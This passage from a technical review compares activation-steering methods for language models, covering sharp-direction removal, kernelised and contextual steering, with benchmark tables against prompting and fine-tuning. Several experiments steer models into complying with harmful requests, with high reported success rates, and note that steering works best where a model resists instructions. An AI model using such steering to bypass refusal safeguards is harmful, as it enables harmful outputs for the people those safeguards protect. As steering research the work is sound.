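Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, keep the vector fixed but remove a small part that they think causes erratic results. They score a vector v with a loss L(v), the average of −log p over a set of prompts, where p is the probability of a word that would begin the desired answer, such as "I" in "I can't help with that". The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to v. For a direction u of length 1, uᵀHu is the curvature of the loss along u. Sharp directions are those with the greatest curvature, positive or negative.

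A small component along a sharp direction can have a large effect. Suppose the curvature is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, and v = (0.2, 0.98). The second-order change in the loss is

½(100 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.98²) ≈ 2.0 + 0.5.

The first coordinate holds only 4% of the vector's squared length but causes about 80% of this change.

The method subtracts the part of v that lies in the 15 sharpest directions. Covariance projection and robust means also refine a direction, but they use statistics of the examples, whereas this method uses the response of the later layers. In these models, the two kinds of information were nearly unrelated, since the sharp directions overlapped with the directions of greatest variation about as little as random directions would.

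Azizi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. They computed each difference of means from 20 pairs and evaluated it on separate prompts of the same kind. The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of the squared length, but removing it improved the generated text in all 25 comparisons, which covered every behaviour except toxicity. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. The original vector was meant to strengthen refusal but lowered this rate to 36–44%, while removing the sharp part from the vector raised it to 88–98%.

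The baseline was unusually poor because the original vector pointed the wrong way for three of the four behaviours at most layers. But cleaning did more than correct the sign. On refusal, it outperformed reversing the original vector by 23 to 38 points. It also helped on sentiment, where the original vector didn't point the wrong way, raising the score from 0.67 to 0.97 at one layer of Mistral.

The explanation is less convincing than the results. Azizi and colleagues report that steering with the sharp part alone backfired on 53% to 100% of inputs. Their formula, however, counts steering as backfiring whenever the unwanted word remains more likely than the wanted one, even if steering narrowed the gap. By the same measure, random vectors backfired on 60% to 86% of inputs in most tests. The Hessian also describes the average loss, so a direction could have high curvature on every input without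 its effect varying between inputs.

### A direction that changes with the activation

Kernelised steering changes the direction itself. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, measure the similarity of two activations with a function called a kernel, usually

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²),

which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. An activation's score is its average similarity to the positive examples minus its average similarity to the negative ones. The method takes a step of fixed length in whichever direction raises the score fastest, so nearby positive examples attract the activation and nearby negative ones repel it. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, the direction is always the difference of means.

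Suppose the negative examples are at 0 on a line and the positive ones are at −3 and 3. The difference of means is zero, so ordinary steering does nothing. With σ = 2, kernelised steering moves an activation at 1 towards 3 and one at −1 towards −3.

It can also move an activation the wrong way. With one negative example at 0, one positive example at 3 and σ = 3, the positive example pulls an activation at −2 to the right with a force of 0.14, while the negative example pushes it to the left with a force of 0.18. The activation therefore moves away from the positive example, whereas the difference of means would always move it to the right. Real sets contain many examples, which smooths out such effects, but an input beyond the range of the examples could still be moved the wrong way.

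In the main trial, Abdullaev and colleagues tested six behaviours, using questions accompanied by a standing instruction that discouraged the behaviour. They chose the settings on 50 questions per behaviour and tested on another 50. The table shows the average probability of the target answer, followed by the average score on five tests of general ability.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
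| No steering | 21.8% / 71.7 | 31.7% / 69.7 |
| Difference of means | 80.5% / 59.0 | 66.3% / 58.8 |
| Kernelised, default kernel | 82.5% / 58.7 | 70.5% / 62.6 |
| Kernelised, best of five kernels | 83.9% / 56.5 | 81.3% / 62.3 |

Most of the large gain on Mistral came from replacing the default kernel. One alternative, the cosine kernel, averaged 81.1% when used for all six behaviours, so choosing a kernel separately for each behaviour added almost nothing. Every method considerably damaged general ability.

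One test steered models to comply with harmful requests, using examples from four datasets and test requests from a fifth. This is a mild shift, since the examples and the test requests are all plainly worded harmful requests. The success rate rose from 91% to 96% in Qwen and from 76% to 86% in Gemma, and stayed at 94% in Llama. In an image generator, Abdullaev and colleagues' method induced a "cyberpunk" style more strongly than a rival method at most steering strengths, and the pictures still matched their prompts.

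### Parameters, data and computation

All five methods require little computation compared with running the model, but they differ in where they require it. In the table, n is the number of coordinates in an activation.

| Method | Extra numbers per layer | Extra data | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | Main directions of variation, plus a mean and covariance | None, but someone must sort prompts by the model's own behaviour | A projection and a quadratic equation per token |
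| DSAS | n + 1 | 32 neutral sentences | About 2n operations per token |
| Contextual steering | n + 1 | 10 written answers | One to four minutes of training, then about 2n operations per token |
| Sharp removal | None | 12 prompts and a target word | Under two minutes per layer, then none |
| Kernelised steering | 256n in the refusal test | None | A comparison with every stored example per token |

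Contextual steering was faster to set up than steering with a fixed strength. On Qwen, training took 168 seconds, while testing fixed strengths took about an hour because the model had to write full answers at each one. Kernelised steering is harder to run with fewer resources. Approximating the kernel with 64 of the stored examples cut the success rate on harmful requests from 96% to 22% in Qwen and from 94% to 3% in Llama.

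Sharp removal seems the easiest to justify because it adds no overhead when the model runs. DSAS makes most sense when only a few inputs need steering. Contextual steering is best suited to complex tasks where a fixed steering strength fails and someone can write the answers.

### Comparison with prompting and fine-tuning

A fixed vector is a weak baseline. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The steering score runs from 0 to 2, as in the topic-skew experiment, which used the same benchmark. The table also shows how well each method detected the concept.

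| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (trained direction) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Probe direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoRA trains small additions to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to its activations. The difference of means scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The probe direction detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well, as the theory of filters and patterns predicts.

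Adaptive methods have since closed much of this gap. On ten of Hsu and colleagues' tasks, contextual steering averaged 86.3% in Qwen, and prompting for the behaviour averaged 86.8%. On the eleventh, complying with harmful requests, prompting reached 13% and contextual steering 88%, so steering is most useful where the model resists instructions. Contextual steering also beat LoRA by about 15 points in Qwen when both were given ten written answers. With 100 answers, its lead was one point, and in the 8-billion-parameter Llama both kinds of fine-tuning did better than contextual steering.

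The broadest recent comparison is *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, released in October 2026. It tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects in areas including knowledge, mathematics and safety. It did not test any of the five methods above, but it included A-PSR, which is similar to contextual steering. A-PSR adds a trained direction at every layer and sets the strength separately for each token. It beat prompting on AxBench's own score. But no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also causing more side effects, on an equally weighted average of 11 measures.

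The suite's test in four other languages, described earlier, provides a real distribution shift. The table gives results for the smaller Gemma, first in English and then averaged over the other languages. Ratings run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept rating | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 100% |
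| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 46% |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 43% |

Steering with the difference of means expressed the concept as strongly in the new languages as in English, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A-PSR lost little. FLAS also adapts to the activation, using a trained network to compute how to move it, but it lost more than half of its effect on the concept.
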